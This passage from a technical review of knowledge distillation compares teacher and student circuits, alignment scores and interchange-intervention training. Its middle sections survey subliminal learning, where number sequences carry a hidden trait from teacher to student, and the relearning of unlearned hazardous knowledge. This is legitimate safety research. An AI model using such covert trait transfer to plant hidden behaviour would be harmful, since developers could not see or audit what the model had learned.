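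The Llama pair is the most informative because the student does the task at least as well as the teacher, with a logit difference of 4.87 against the teacher's 4.18. Eight of the student's components lowered performance by at least 20% when removed, compared with two of the teacher's. In both models, removing the MLP in layer 0 or layer 1 eliminated performance entirely. The student's other six components are all in its last three layers, and removing one head there, L15H22, lowered performance by 74%. The counts are much closer at a 10% threshold. Haskins and Adams report that 2.27% of the student's components and 0.95% of the teacher's lowered performance by more than 10% when removed, which works out to 12 components in the student and 10 in the teacher. The student therefore depends more heavily on a few late components, but about as many components matter in each model.

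The BERT results are harder to interpret because both models are weak at the task. DistilBERT's logit difference was 0.49 on 100 prompts and −0.17 on a larger set of 384, so percentage drops from it mean little. The results still show that a component can have similar activations in teacher and student without both models depending on it. The activations of the last-layer MLPs in BERT and DistilBERT had a cosine similarity of 0.93, but removing the MLP reduced the teacher's performance by 77% and the student's by only 5%.

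### The influence-weighted alignment score

Tracing a circuit by hand takes too long for large models, so Haskins and Adams proposed a score that compares all components automatically. It first measures each component's influence on the task. Let $\Delta_m$ be the average logit difference of model $m$, and $\Delta_{m\setminus c}$ its value after removing component $c$. The influence is

$$I_m(c) = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_m - \Delta_{m\setminus c})}{\max_{c'} \max(0,\ \Delta_m - \Delta_{m\setminus c'})}$$

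The most important component in each model has an influence of 1, and a component whose removal helps has an influence of 0.

The score then pairs each teacher component with the most similar student component of the same type. For heads, the similarity is the cosine similarity between their average activations. For MLPs, it compares the three main directions in which their activations vary. Several teacher components can share one student partner. For pair $j$ of $n$, let $s_j$ be the similarity, $t_j$ the influence of the teacher's component and $u_j$ the influence of the student's. The alignment score is

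$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j\,\big(1-|t_j-u_j|\big)$$

A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.3 contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The table shows the scores next to the logit differences, calculated from the averages and gaps that Haskins and Adams report. In the indirect object task, a model chooses between two names.

| Task | Pair | Teacher's logit difference | Student's logit difference | Alignment score |
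|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Llama and Minitron | 3.24 | 2.53 | 0.98 |
| Number sequences | Llama and Minitron | 4.18 | 4.87 | 0.98 |
| Number sequences | GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 6.12 | 3.92 | 0.95 |
| Sequences of number words | GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 3.85 | −1.68 | 0.94 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 3.16 | −0.54 | 0.92 |
| Number sequences | BERT and DistilBERT | 0.72 | −0.17 | 0.89 |
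| Indirect object | BERT and DistilBERT | 3.15 | 1.35 | 0.88 |
| Sequences of number words | BERT and DistilBERT | −0.08 | −0.73 | 0.84 |

Haskins and Adams conclude that a gap in performance is a poor guide to internal similarity. The same results show that the score is a poor guide to whether the student has kept the teacher's ability. DistilGPT-2 prefers the wrong answer on both number words and indirect objects, yet scores 0.94 and 0.92. DistilBERT can do the indirect object task but scores only 0.88.

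This happens because most components have almost no influence on any one task, and the formula counts two components with no influence as agreeing perfectly. Suppose a teacher has 100 components, each with a similarity of 0.95 to its partner in the student. Ninety-five have no influence in either model. The other five have an influence of 1 in the teacher and 0 in the student. The student has lost every component that mattered, but the score is still 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

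Two other choices make the score less sensitive. Dividing each model's influences by its largest one removes any difference in scale, so a student whose best head adds almost nothing can match a teacher whose best head adds several logits. Averaging head activations over prompts removes the content that varies between them, such as which number comes next, and a swap would test that content.

Haskins and Adams tested the score by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the student's activations, and the score fell to about 0.2. This shows that it detects widespread damage, which is easier than detecting the loss of one ability. Two unrelated models, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, scored 0.77 on number sequences, so the useful range is narrower than 0 to 1. The score also depends on how it is calculated. For GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on number sequences, it fell from 0.945 to 0.865 with 100 prompts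 instead of 384, and it ranged from 0.812 to 0.948 depending on how components were matched and their influence scaled. The ranking of the three pairs did not change, but these shifts are larger than the differences between tasks for DistilGPT-2.

They recommend using the score alongside the average drop from removing components, mainly to choose between students that perform about equally well. This would prevent a failed student from being mistaken for a faithful one. But the score would still compare activations and importance, whereas IIA compares the models' answers after matched swaps.

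### The indirect object task

Faumi and Sumanathilaka started from two circuits that earlier researchers mapped in GPT-2. In the indirect object task, a prompt might read "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", and the correct next word is "Mary". In GPT-2's circuit, early heads detect the repeated name, "John", heads in layers 7 and 8 turn attention away from it, and "name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 copy the remaining name to the output.

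GPT-2 chose the right name for 94.8% of 1,000 prompts, and DistilGPT-2 did so for 35.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so DistilGPT-2 is systematically wrong. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may favour whichever name appears more often, but they did not test this.

The patching experiment used a corrupted version of each prompt, with three different names so that no name repeats, and restored one head at a time from the clean run. Restoring the seven heads tested in DistilGPT-2 recovered almost none of the logit difference. Two heads that detect repetition had a small but statistically significant effect.

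Patching is of little use here because it measures how much of a model's preference for the right answer a head restores, and DistilGPT-2 has no such preference even on clean prompts. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also calculated how much each layer adds directly to the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's. The largest contribution was 2.74 in GPT-2, from layer 9, and 0.017 in the student. They found that some student heads had attention patterns similar to those of some name movers, with correlations as high as 0.78, but none of these heads attended selectively to the right name.

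They argue that this failure is not visible in perplexity. DistilGPT-2's perplexity on children's stories was 17.6, against 11.5 for GPT-2, but that gap does not show which ability the student had lost. A simple accuracy test on the task reveals the failure without any intervention. The result is therefore not an example of a student that matches its teacher's answers but computes them differently.

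### The greater-than task

The other circuit completes greater-than prompts, such as the earlier one about a war that began in 1732. The student does nearly as well as its teacher on this task, with an accuracy of 87.3% compared with 94.0%. It assigns valid years a total probability of 0.750, while GPT-2 assigns them 0.855.

In GPT-2, early heads read the starting year, and heads and MLPs from layer 9 upwards use it to raise the probability of later years. Head L9H1 contributes most directly to the answer. In DistilGPT-2, the largest contributions come from layer 4, including head L4H1. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found an average correlation of 0.945 between the attention patterns of L9H1 and L4H1. In every example they list, both heads attended to the last two digits of the starting year.

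They also patched two heads that read the year, L0H1 and L1H5, in both models. Restoring L0H1 recovered 0.61 of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts in GPT-2 and 0.52 in DistilGPT-2. Restoring L1H5 recovered 0.56 and 0.47. The reported scores imply that they divided both models' effects by the same gap, so DistilGPT-2's figures may not be shares of its own gap. They did not patch L4H1, so the evidence that it does the same job as L9H1 comes from its attention pattern and its direct contribution to the answer. They list tests of the whole causal chain as future work.

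Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives distillation if the student has enough layers for its steps. Comparing two circuits cannot establish this, since they differ in many other ways. Both depend on heads in GPT-2's layers 9 to 11, so their position in the teacher does not explain why one survived. The indirect object circuit does have more sequential steps, but DistilBERT also has only six layers and still ranks the right name above the wrong one. This is only suggestive evidence against a simple depth limit, because BERT-type models process text in both directions and may solve the task differently.

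### The same pair of heads in both studies

Both studies independently paired the teacher's L9H1 with the student's L4H1, one on number sequences and the other on years, so the heads probably have related roles. Haskins and Adams showed, by removing heads, that both matter for number sequences.

The heads attend to the same place, but their outputs differ, so they are not interchangeable. Haskins and Adams checked which words each head's output pushes the model towards. The right next number was among the top five for 87% of prompts with the teacher's head and 97% with the student's. The teacher's head also promoted a copy of the last number given, which was among the top five for 59% of prompts, compared with only 4% for the student's.

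DistilGPT-2's initialization probably explains the pairing. The student started from copied GPT-2 layers. If these were the layers listed for DistilBERT (0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11), its layer 4 began as the teacher's layer 9, and L4H1 began as an exact copy of L9H1. The other two pairs in the number-sequence circuit fit too, since L2H4 would have started as L4H4 and L3H11 as L7H11. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe the greater-than result as "active remapping" of a late head into an earlier layer, but on this account copying put the head there before distillation began, and training kept it.

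The same list may explain why Haskins and Adams found no student counterpart for the teacher's L1H5 or for a similar head in BERT's layer 1. They suggest that students discard this function because it matters less, but layer 1 is not on the list, so the students may never have had these heads. However, Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the student's own L1H5 has a strong effect on the greater-than task. Either the student learned this function again or a different head took it over, and the two studies don't show which.

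Copying also weakens the patching result on indirect objects. Faumi and Sumanathilaka chose student heads with the same layer and head numbers as the teacher's, and treated the teacher's heads in layers 6 to 11 as absent from the student. If the list of copied layers is right, the student's L4H11 started as a copy of the teacher's L9H11. The teacher's L4H11 attends to the previous word, and Haskins and Adams found that function in the student's L2H11, with an almost identical attention pattern. Five of the seven heads in the patching test would be matched to the wrong teacher head. The student's poor accuracy doesn't depend on this matching, but the test cannot show which parts of the circuit the student has lost.

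Faumi and Sumanathilaka's own comparison of layers supports the same conclusion. They used a similarity measure on which 1 means two layers represent a set of texts identically, up to rotation and scale. The student's last layer scored 0.790 with the teacher's last layer but only 0.314 with the teacher's layer 5.

A matched swap between prompts with different years would directly test whether the paired heads L9H1 and L4H1 carry the same information, as well as whether both matter.

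### Distilled reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1 is a large model that reasons in text before answering, and its developers trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on its written solutions. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) examined three of the Qwen students, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They compared each student with its base model, the Qwen model before distillation, and not with DeepSeek-R1.

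Baek and Tegmark trained sparse crosscoders with 32,768 features on activations from the middle of each network. A sparse crosscoder describes the activations of two models with one shared list of features. Each feature has a strength on a given text and one direction in each model's activations. If the direction is much longer in the student than in the base model, the feature belongs mainly to the student. Most features had directions of about equal length in both models. The features most specific to the students included some active on expressions of doubt about earlier reasoning, often at the word "wait", and some active on checks of a calculation.

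These lengths only describe the models' representations, but two of Baek and Tegmark's experiments show that features affect the student's output. In one, they removed frequently active features whose directions were longer in the student, and the student's logits for words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively" fell sharply. In the other, they added a single feature's direction to the student's activations. One feature made the student reason at extreme length about "What is 5−1?", and another made it reach its answer sooner.

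Removing the same features from the base model barely changed its logits. This is partly because the features were selected for having shorter directions in the base model, and removing a shorter direction changes the activations less. The remaining result concerns only representations, specifically how closely activations for related pairs of words, such as man and woman or king and queen, form parallelograms. The 14-billion-parameter student did better than its base model on every type of relation, while the smallest student generally did worse than its base model. Whether these parallelograms affect reasoning is unknown.

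In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the same intervention to a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and its distilled version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The two models have the same architecture, so corresponding layers are known in advance. The researchers built a steering vector from the base model's activations shortly before points where the distilled model abandons a line of reasoning. Adding the vector to layer 10 of the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model had no such effect at any strength they tried.

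A vector built from the distilled model's activations pointed in a similar direction (cosine similarity 0.74) and also failed to affect the base model. Both models therefore contain the direction, but only the distilled one uses it to reconsider its reasoning. Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation reused an existing representation. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports similar evidence from one case of hesitation in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. Both papers describe how distillation changed the student, but neither compares the student with its teacher, so whether DeepSeek-R1 reconsiders its reasoning in the same way remains an open question.

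Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, looked for the change in the weights of students with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They trained each student through a small add-on to its weights, then removed a few directions shared by add-ons trained on reasoning teachers. The students then used words such as "wait" at 0.2% to 10% of their previous rate and wrote short, complete solutions instead. In many cases, though, removing random directions of equal total size worked nearly as well, so this behaviour may not be stored specifically in the shared directions.

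### Larger teachers and students

*Characterize Then Distill* is the most detailed comparison of heads in a larger teacher and its students. Its teacher, Qwen3-14B, assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. To measure how much a set of heads contributes to the choice of code, the study copies their outputs from a run on one patient's summary into a run on another's and calculates how much of the first run's choice returns. When the choice was between similar codes, copying the outputs of the teacher's 40 most important heads restored 85% of it.

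The students' results depended on their starting model. In Qwen3-4B, the top 40 heads restored 79% before training and 84% after ordinary distillation on the teacher's text. In SmolLM3-3B, from another model family, they restored only 48% after the same kind of distillation. A version of SmolLM3-3B that also learned where to direct its attention reached 77%, with no detected difference in task performance.

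In this study, two students with the same design and about the same score respond very differently to the same kind of intervention. But they are poor examples of successful students, since both scored around 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and fewer than 40% of their answers were in a usable form. The study also describes concentration in a few heads as an advantage because it makes decisions easier to inspect. Haskins and Adams see it as fragility, but a student can be both easier to inspect and fragile.

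*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, the study of interactions between input words, uses teachers with up to 13 billion parameters. It compares the strongest 10% of interactions in the teacher with the strongest 10% in the student. Two random selections of that size would overlap by 10%. With LLaMA-13B as the teacher and LLaMA-7B as the student, the overlap was 21% before distillation and between 22% and 32% after it, depending on the method, so most of the strongest interactions still differed.

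Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OPMD*, inserted a teacher's activations into a smaller student while it solved competition mathematics problems. The two models have different widths, so the activations had to pass through a learned map. One map made the teacher's activations as close as possible to the student's own, but inserting them could severely disrupt the student's text. Another map, trained to improve the student's performance, raised its accuracy when activations were inserted at a range of depths. Activations that closely resemble the student's can thus be unusable to its later layers. The second map's success does not show that the two models share a mechanism, because the map was trained to produce better answers and may itself account for some of the improvement.

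## When training on outputs alone carries internals across

Many different internals can produce the same outputs, and which ones the student learns depends partly on its starting weights. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs alone can also make their internals more alike.

The clearest evidence is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and collaborators reported the effect in 2025. In their main experiment, a language model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and another copy of the same model came to prefer owls after training on them.

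Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with cats, using the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers. This rose to 91.1% after training on numbers from a copy that preferred cats, but was 2.9% after training on numbers from an unbiased copy, so the extra training alone did not cause the increase.

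A smaller experiment shows that the student's internals change. The teacher is a network trained to recognise digits, with ten logits for the digits and a few spare logits that have no task. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and learns only to match the teacher's spare logits on images of random noise, so it never sees a digit or a label. Li and colleagues found that it classified 75.2% of test digits correctly. A student with different starting weights scored 9.5%, which is about chance. Training on the spare logits does not change the weights that turn hidden activations into digit logits, so the improvement must come from the hidden layer. When they froze that layer, accuracy stayed at chance.

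### Why a small step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and collaborators explained the effect with a proof about a single small training step, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate in a simple form. Suppose that teacher and student both start from the weights $\theta_0$, and that the teacher's training changes its weights by $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on each output the student will learn to match. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

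$$\delta = \eta J^\top J \Delta$$

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

$$\Delta^\top \delta = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore points partly towards the teacher whenever training has changed the teacher's outputs on the distillation data, whatever those data are about, and it never points away from the teacher.

In a network with two weights and one output, if the teacher's weights change by $(1, -0.5)$ and $J = (2, 1)$, the outputs differ by 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's weights change by $(0.3, 0.15)$. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the distance between the student's and teacher's weights falls from 1.12 to 0.96.

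This also explains how the trait passes to the student. If the teacher learned the trait by taking one small step down its own training loss, $\Delta$ points down that loss. A student step that has a positive component along $\Delta$ then lowers the same loss, even though the student never trains on the teacher's training data.

The argument requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Otherwise, most of the difference in their outputs comes from the different starting weights, and the networks are too far apart for the approximation to hold. The argument also requires the teacher's change to be small. In Zhang and Chen's experiments with small networks, students did better as the teacher moved further from the starting point, up to a limit, and worse beyond it.

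The distillation data must also reflect the change in the teacher. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing. Each student started from the weights its teacher had before this training, and learned only to match the teacher's digit logits on images of digits. In a network with four hidden units, the student confused the two items 41% as often as its teacher did. Students picked up less of the confusion in wider versions of this network, and almost none in two small convolutional networks. A shared starting point may therefore have little effect when the student is trained only on ordinary outputs from an unrelated task.

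The proof covers one training step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran the digit experiment 100 times with three spare logits. At each step, they compared the gradient of the distillation loss with the gradient that would improve digit recognition. The cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075 but was positive on 78% of steps, and the students' accuracy averaged 55.3%.

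They then removed from each training step the part that would have improved digit recognition. Students trained this way from the same starting points matched the spare logits on the distillation data as closely as before, but their digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, about chance. A shared starting point therefore makes similar internals likely under ordinary training, but does not guarantee them.

### Teachers and students from different models

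In the language-model experiments, the shared starting point is a fully pretrained model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues tested whether a related model would also work. They told a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to love cats, collected number sequences it generated, and trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on them. The table shows how often each student chose the cat.

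| Student | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, same model as the teacher | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| 0.5 billion | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| 3 billion | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| 14 billion | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Only the copy of the teacher's own model acquired the preference. The 67.7% is an average over six runs that varied a lot, with a 95% interval from 49% to 86%. Training Qwen on numbers from OLMo, a different model family, also did not transfer preferences for cats, dogs or tigers, and neither did training OLMo on numbers from Qwen.

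Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that some transfer is possible between different models. They used versions of Pythia, a small language model, that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining texts, or both. The table shows the share of students that ended with a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student, and the median gain in probability among those students.

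| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random start, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random start, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four percentages are well above chance, so transfer can happen without a shared start, but it is much weaker. Starting from the same pretrained weights matters most. Sharing only the random weights from before pretraining helped in Pythia but not in OLMo, where 37% of students beat every control either way. The strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the students' general ability to predict text.

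These students learned from numbers the teacher had written. Tang and colleagues instead used on-policy distillation with the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, and pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage over pairs of different models. But those probabilities include those for animal names, which directly reveal the preference. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, excluding animal names sharply reduced transfer between copies of the same model and almost eliminated it from a 160-million-parameter Pythia to a 410-million-parameter one. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore be ordinary distillation of the preference.

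### Steering vector distillation

Blank and colleagues propose that what passes from teacher to student is a steering vector. An instruction such as "You love cats" pushes the model's activations in roughly the same direction on every prompt, and the student learns to apply that push without the instruction. They define the two pushes as

$$v_T = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{cat instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\big]$$

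$$v_S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_S(\text{neutral instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a number prompt, $h$ is the original model's activation in the residual stream and $h_S$ is the trained student's. The cosine similarity between the student's shift and $v_T$ rose steadily during training. For control students trained on numbers from a model with a neutral instruction, it stayed at about 0.1.

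Interventions showed that both vectors affect behaviour. When Blank and colleagues removed $v_T$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Students acquired it when the teacher wrote the numbers without the instruction but with $v_T$ added to its activations. In the trained student, resetting the activation along $v_S$ to the original model's value removed more than half of the preference, but not all of it.

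They then tested whether students learn whatever vector the teacher is steered with, even a meaningless one. They steered the original Qwen model with one vector at a time while it wrote 100,000 number sequences, and trained students on the sequences. Some of the vectors were random. Others represented a style or mood, such as pirate speech, Shakespearean English or happiness. For every vector, including the random ones, the similarity between the student's shift and the vector exceeded 0.5 within 1,000 training steps. Two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional activation space would usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

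The students' behaviour changed recognisably only when the vector also changed the original model's behaviour. Vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang had little effect on the original model, and the students did not pick up those styles, even though their activations shifted in the right direction. A test of behaviour alone would have missed this shift.

This account also explains why the teacher's own model learns so much more than other models. A steering vector has side effects on which numbers a model writes, and those effects depend on the details of the model's weights. Adding $v_T$ to a model helped it predict the numbers that the same model had written under the instruction, but adding OLMo's vector to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

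However, the teacher and student were the same network apart from one change, so almost all of their internals matched before training began. The experiments therefore show that outputs can transmit a small difference, but not that they can transmit a whole mechanism. A student with half as many layers as its teacher has far more to learn.

How much of the teacher's internals carries across also depends on the training method. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a known steering vector and measured how accurately students recovered it. Students trained on the teacher's full probabilities recovered it almost exactly from a few hundred examples, while those trained only on the tokens the teacher chose did much worse, even with tens of thousands.

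Most of these students were trained through a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that restricts how the weights can change. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when all of the weights were trained. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all of Pythia's weights, so training all of the weights may prevent transfer only in certain models or training settings.

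The result also depends on the prompt used in the test. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) as training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. An experimenter who tested the student only without the system prompt could conclude that almost nothing had passed on.

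### Relearning a removed skill

A student can also keep internals from its starting weights that its teacher never had. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small teacher on English text only. They then used English and Korean text to distill it into two students of the same design, one starting from random weights and the other from a model that already knew both languages. Distillation taught the second student to respond to Korean as the teacher did, as if it did not know the language.

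Both students learned to match the teacher's outputs closely. Lee and colleagues then gave the teacher and both students the same brief training on Korean. The student that had once known Korean regained it quickly, while the randomly initialized student learned about as slowly as the teacher, which had never known Korean. An arithmetic experiment, in which the missing skills were multiplication and division, gave the same result.

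Retraining is an intervention on the weights, and these two students respond to it differently despite having nearly the same outputs. This is probably because distillation changed the first student only enough to hide its Korean, leaving most of what it had learned in place. The speed of relearning does not show where the model stored that knowledge or how it used it. The comparison with the teacher makes it unlikely that the random-start student was slow simply because distillation had made it hard to train.

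The method also works when the teacher is a model whose skill developers have tried to remove. Such a model usually regains the skill after brief retraining. When Lee and colleagues distilled it into a student with random weights, the student kept the wanted skills and relearned the unwanted one much more slowly. They also tried starting points in between, mixing the old weights with random noise:

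$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is the noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights it replaces. With a larger $\alpha$, the distilled student relearned the skill more slowly, but repairing the student first took more compute. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 was enough to slow relearning noticeably for Korean, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. A student can therefore inherit some of the internals in its starting weights without inheriting all of them.

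Partial noising also slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge in a larger model with 2 billion parameters. But the student's score on a test of general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88%, so general damage to the model may explain some of the slowdown.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) made a similar comparison, using both steering and retraining, among models that all scored about 40% on questions about hazardous knowledge after different removal methods. Weak steering hardly separated the models, so a test with one weak intervention could have made them look equivalent. Under stronger steering, some recovered the knowledge faster than others. Retraining produced a similar pattern, and all the models recovered substantially with enough of it.

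### Starting points in a test

A report of an intervention test should state which weights the student started from: the teacher's own, a selection of its layers, a pretrained model that both share, or random values. It should also give the student's score before distillation. If a student made from copied layers has an IIA of 0.90 after distillation but already had 0.85 before it, most of the match came from copying. This check matters for DistilGPT-2, because copying probably explains why its heads resemble GPT-2's.

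The experimenter should also distil students from several sets of starting weights, using the same data and loss, and compare them at similar output fidelity. Students that start from random weights may need longer training, since DistilBERT did worse with a random start. If only students that start from the teacher's weights pass the intervention test, the outputs alone did not determine the mechanism. If students with random starts pass too, the task and outputs probably favour that mechanism, and a new student is more likely to learn it. When teacher and student have the same shape, starting students from partly noised copies of the teacher's weights can show how much of the shared start they need to pass.

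Two further controls help identify the source of a match. One is a student with the same initial weights but a neutral teacher, which shows how much training alone changes the internals. The other, used in relearning tests, is a model that never had the skill, which shows how fast that architecture learns it from scratch.

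## Training a student to match the teacher under intervention

Developers can also use interventions during training, so that a student learns to respond to them as its teacher does. The idea comes from interchange intervention training, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced in 2021 to make a network match a hand-written algorithm. The experimenter pairs a quantity in the algorithm with a group of neurons, replaces each with the value it takes on a second input, and trains the network to give the algorithm's resulting answer. If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network at those neurons.

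The paper's small true-or-false network, which got 26 of 32 swaps right, shows how little may need to change. Its hidden units are

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. When both inputs are true, the sum is 1.05, which includes 0.05 that each unit gets from the other unit's input. If $h_1$ instead comes from a source in which only $x_1$ is true, it falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The sum is then exactly 1, and the network answers "false" where the algorithm answers "true". A single training step on one swap raised the two large weights by about 0.05 each and lowered the threshold to about 0.95. The network then got all 32 swaps right, and its ordinary answers stayed the same.

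### DIITO

Wu and colleagues put a teacher in the place of the algorithm and called the method DIITO, for distillation interchange intervention training objective. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw two texts, a base and a source.
2. Choose one of the aligned student layers at random, and 30% of the token positions.
3. Run the teacher on the base text with its source activations at the chosen positions in the corresponding layers.
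4. Make the matching swap in the student.
5. Adjust the student's weights to bring its prediction closer to the teacher's.

With the notation used earlier for swaps, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DIITO}} = \sum_{s,b} \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(S, N_S, s, b),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(T, \Pi(N_S), s, b)\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy with the teacher's softened probabilities. Wu and colleagues gave it the same weight as each of DistilBERT's three losses. The swapped-in activation comes from the student's own run on the source, so the gradient flows back through both of the student's runs. The student can therefore learn what to store at a site as well as how to use it.

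Swapping only some of the positions is essential. If both models took every position in a layer from the source, both would continue as if they were reading the source, and the new loss would repeat ordinary distillation.

The teacher was the 12-layer BERT. The students had 6 or 3 layers. They were initialized with layers copied from BERT and trained on WikiText-103, which has about 100 million tokens. The table gives results for the 6-layer students, averaged over 15 runs. The full, middle and late alignments are the three ways of pairing layers described earlier.

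| Training | Perplexity | GLUE | SQuAD, exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT's three losses | 15.69 | 75.80 | 70.23 |
| With swaps, middle alignment | 14.32 | 76.71 | 71.93 |
| With swaps, late alignment | 14.93 | 76.80 | 71.47 |
| With swaps, full alignment | 13.59 | 76.67 | 71.96 |
| Full alignment, plus a cosine loss after the swap | 13.45 | 77.14 | 71.94 |

The paper's headline gains of 1.77% on GLUE and 2.46% on SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, are relative and correspond to 1.34 and 1.73 points. The 3-layer students gained more on GLUE, rising from 67.42 to 69.36 with the full alignment. These improvements are too consistent over 15 runs to be chance.

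Wu and colleagues also report that their student keeps 97% of the published DistilBERT's GLUE score after training on 97% less text. Little of this comes from the swaps, since a student trained on the same text without swaps keeps 95%.

Wu and colleagues report only perplexity and task scores, not interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out texts, and they did not train a control student with a deliberately wrong alignment. Their results therefore show that the swap loss helps accuracy, but not that the teacher's mechanism transferred.

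A simpler possible explanation for the extra accuracy is that the student trains on more examples. Every swap creates another example, with the teacher's probabilities for its answer, so the student gets more information from the same text. A student whose layers were paired with unsuitable teacher layers would get just as many extra examples, so if it gained as much accuracy, the alignment would not explain the improvement. The three alignments in the table differ by only 0.13 points on GLUE, which fits this explanation, but the full alignment has clearly better perplexity.

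A more recent use of the swap loss has a similar gap. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) trained a module to explain the decisions of a fixed classifier of images and text. Part of the module is a copy of the classifier's final layers, and training swaps 20% of the neurons in both. They found that the swap loss improved the module's match with the classifier in most cases, but they added it together with a penalty that pulls the copy's weights towards the original's. Two networks with equal weights respond alike to every swap on the same input, so the comparison does not isolate the swap loss's contribution.

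### Circuit Distillation

Other methods train a student to match selected internal parts of its teacher and then test the result with an intervention. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) start from a circuit that earlier work located in the teacher. Their teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the students had 1 and 3 billion parameters. One of their two tasks was entity tracking, in which a model reads where several objects are and completes a sentence such as "Box C contains the …". The other asks what a character in a story believes, for instance about an object that someone moved while the character was away.

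To decide which student head should learn from which teacher head, Wadhwa and colleagues ablated each head and measured the model's remaining accuracy. Let $P_S$ be the student's normal accuracy, $P_S^{-i}$ its accuracy without head $i$, and $P_T^{-j}$ the teacher's accuracy without head $j$. They paired each student head with the teacher head that minimises

$$\big|(P_S - P_S^{-i}) - (P_S - P_T^{-j})\big| = \big|P_T^{-j} - P_S^{-i}\big|$$

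They intended this rule to pair heads of similar importance, but both of its terms use the student's normal accuracy, which cancels out. The rule therefore pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models equally accurate. On entity tracking, the teacher's accuracy was 0.85 and the 3-billion-parameter student's was 0.72. If removing a student head lowers the student's accuracy by 2 points, to 0.70, its ideal partner is a teacher head whose removal lowers the teacher's accuracy by 15 points, also to 0.70.

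Training then makes the activations of paired heads more similar, as measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA). Like the RSA measure described earlier, CKA starts from a table for each head of how similar its activations are on every pair of inputs. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables after centring, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(L^2)}}$$

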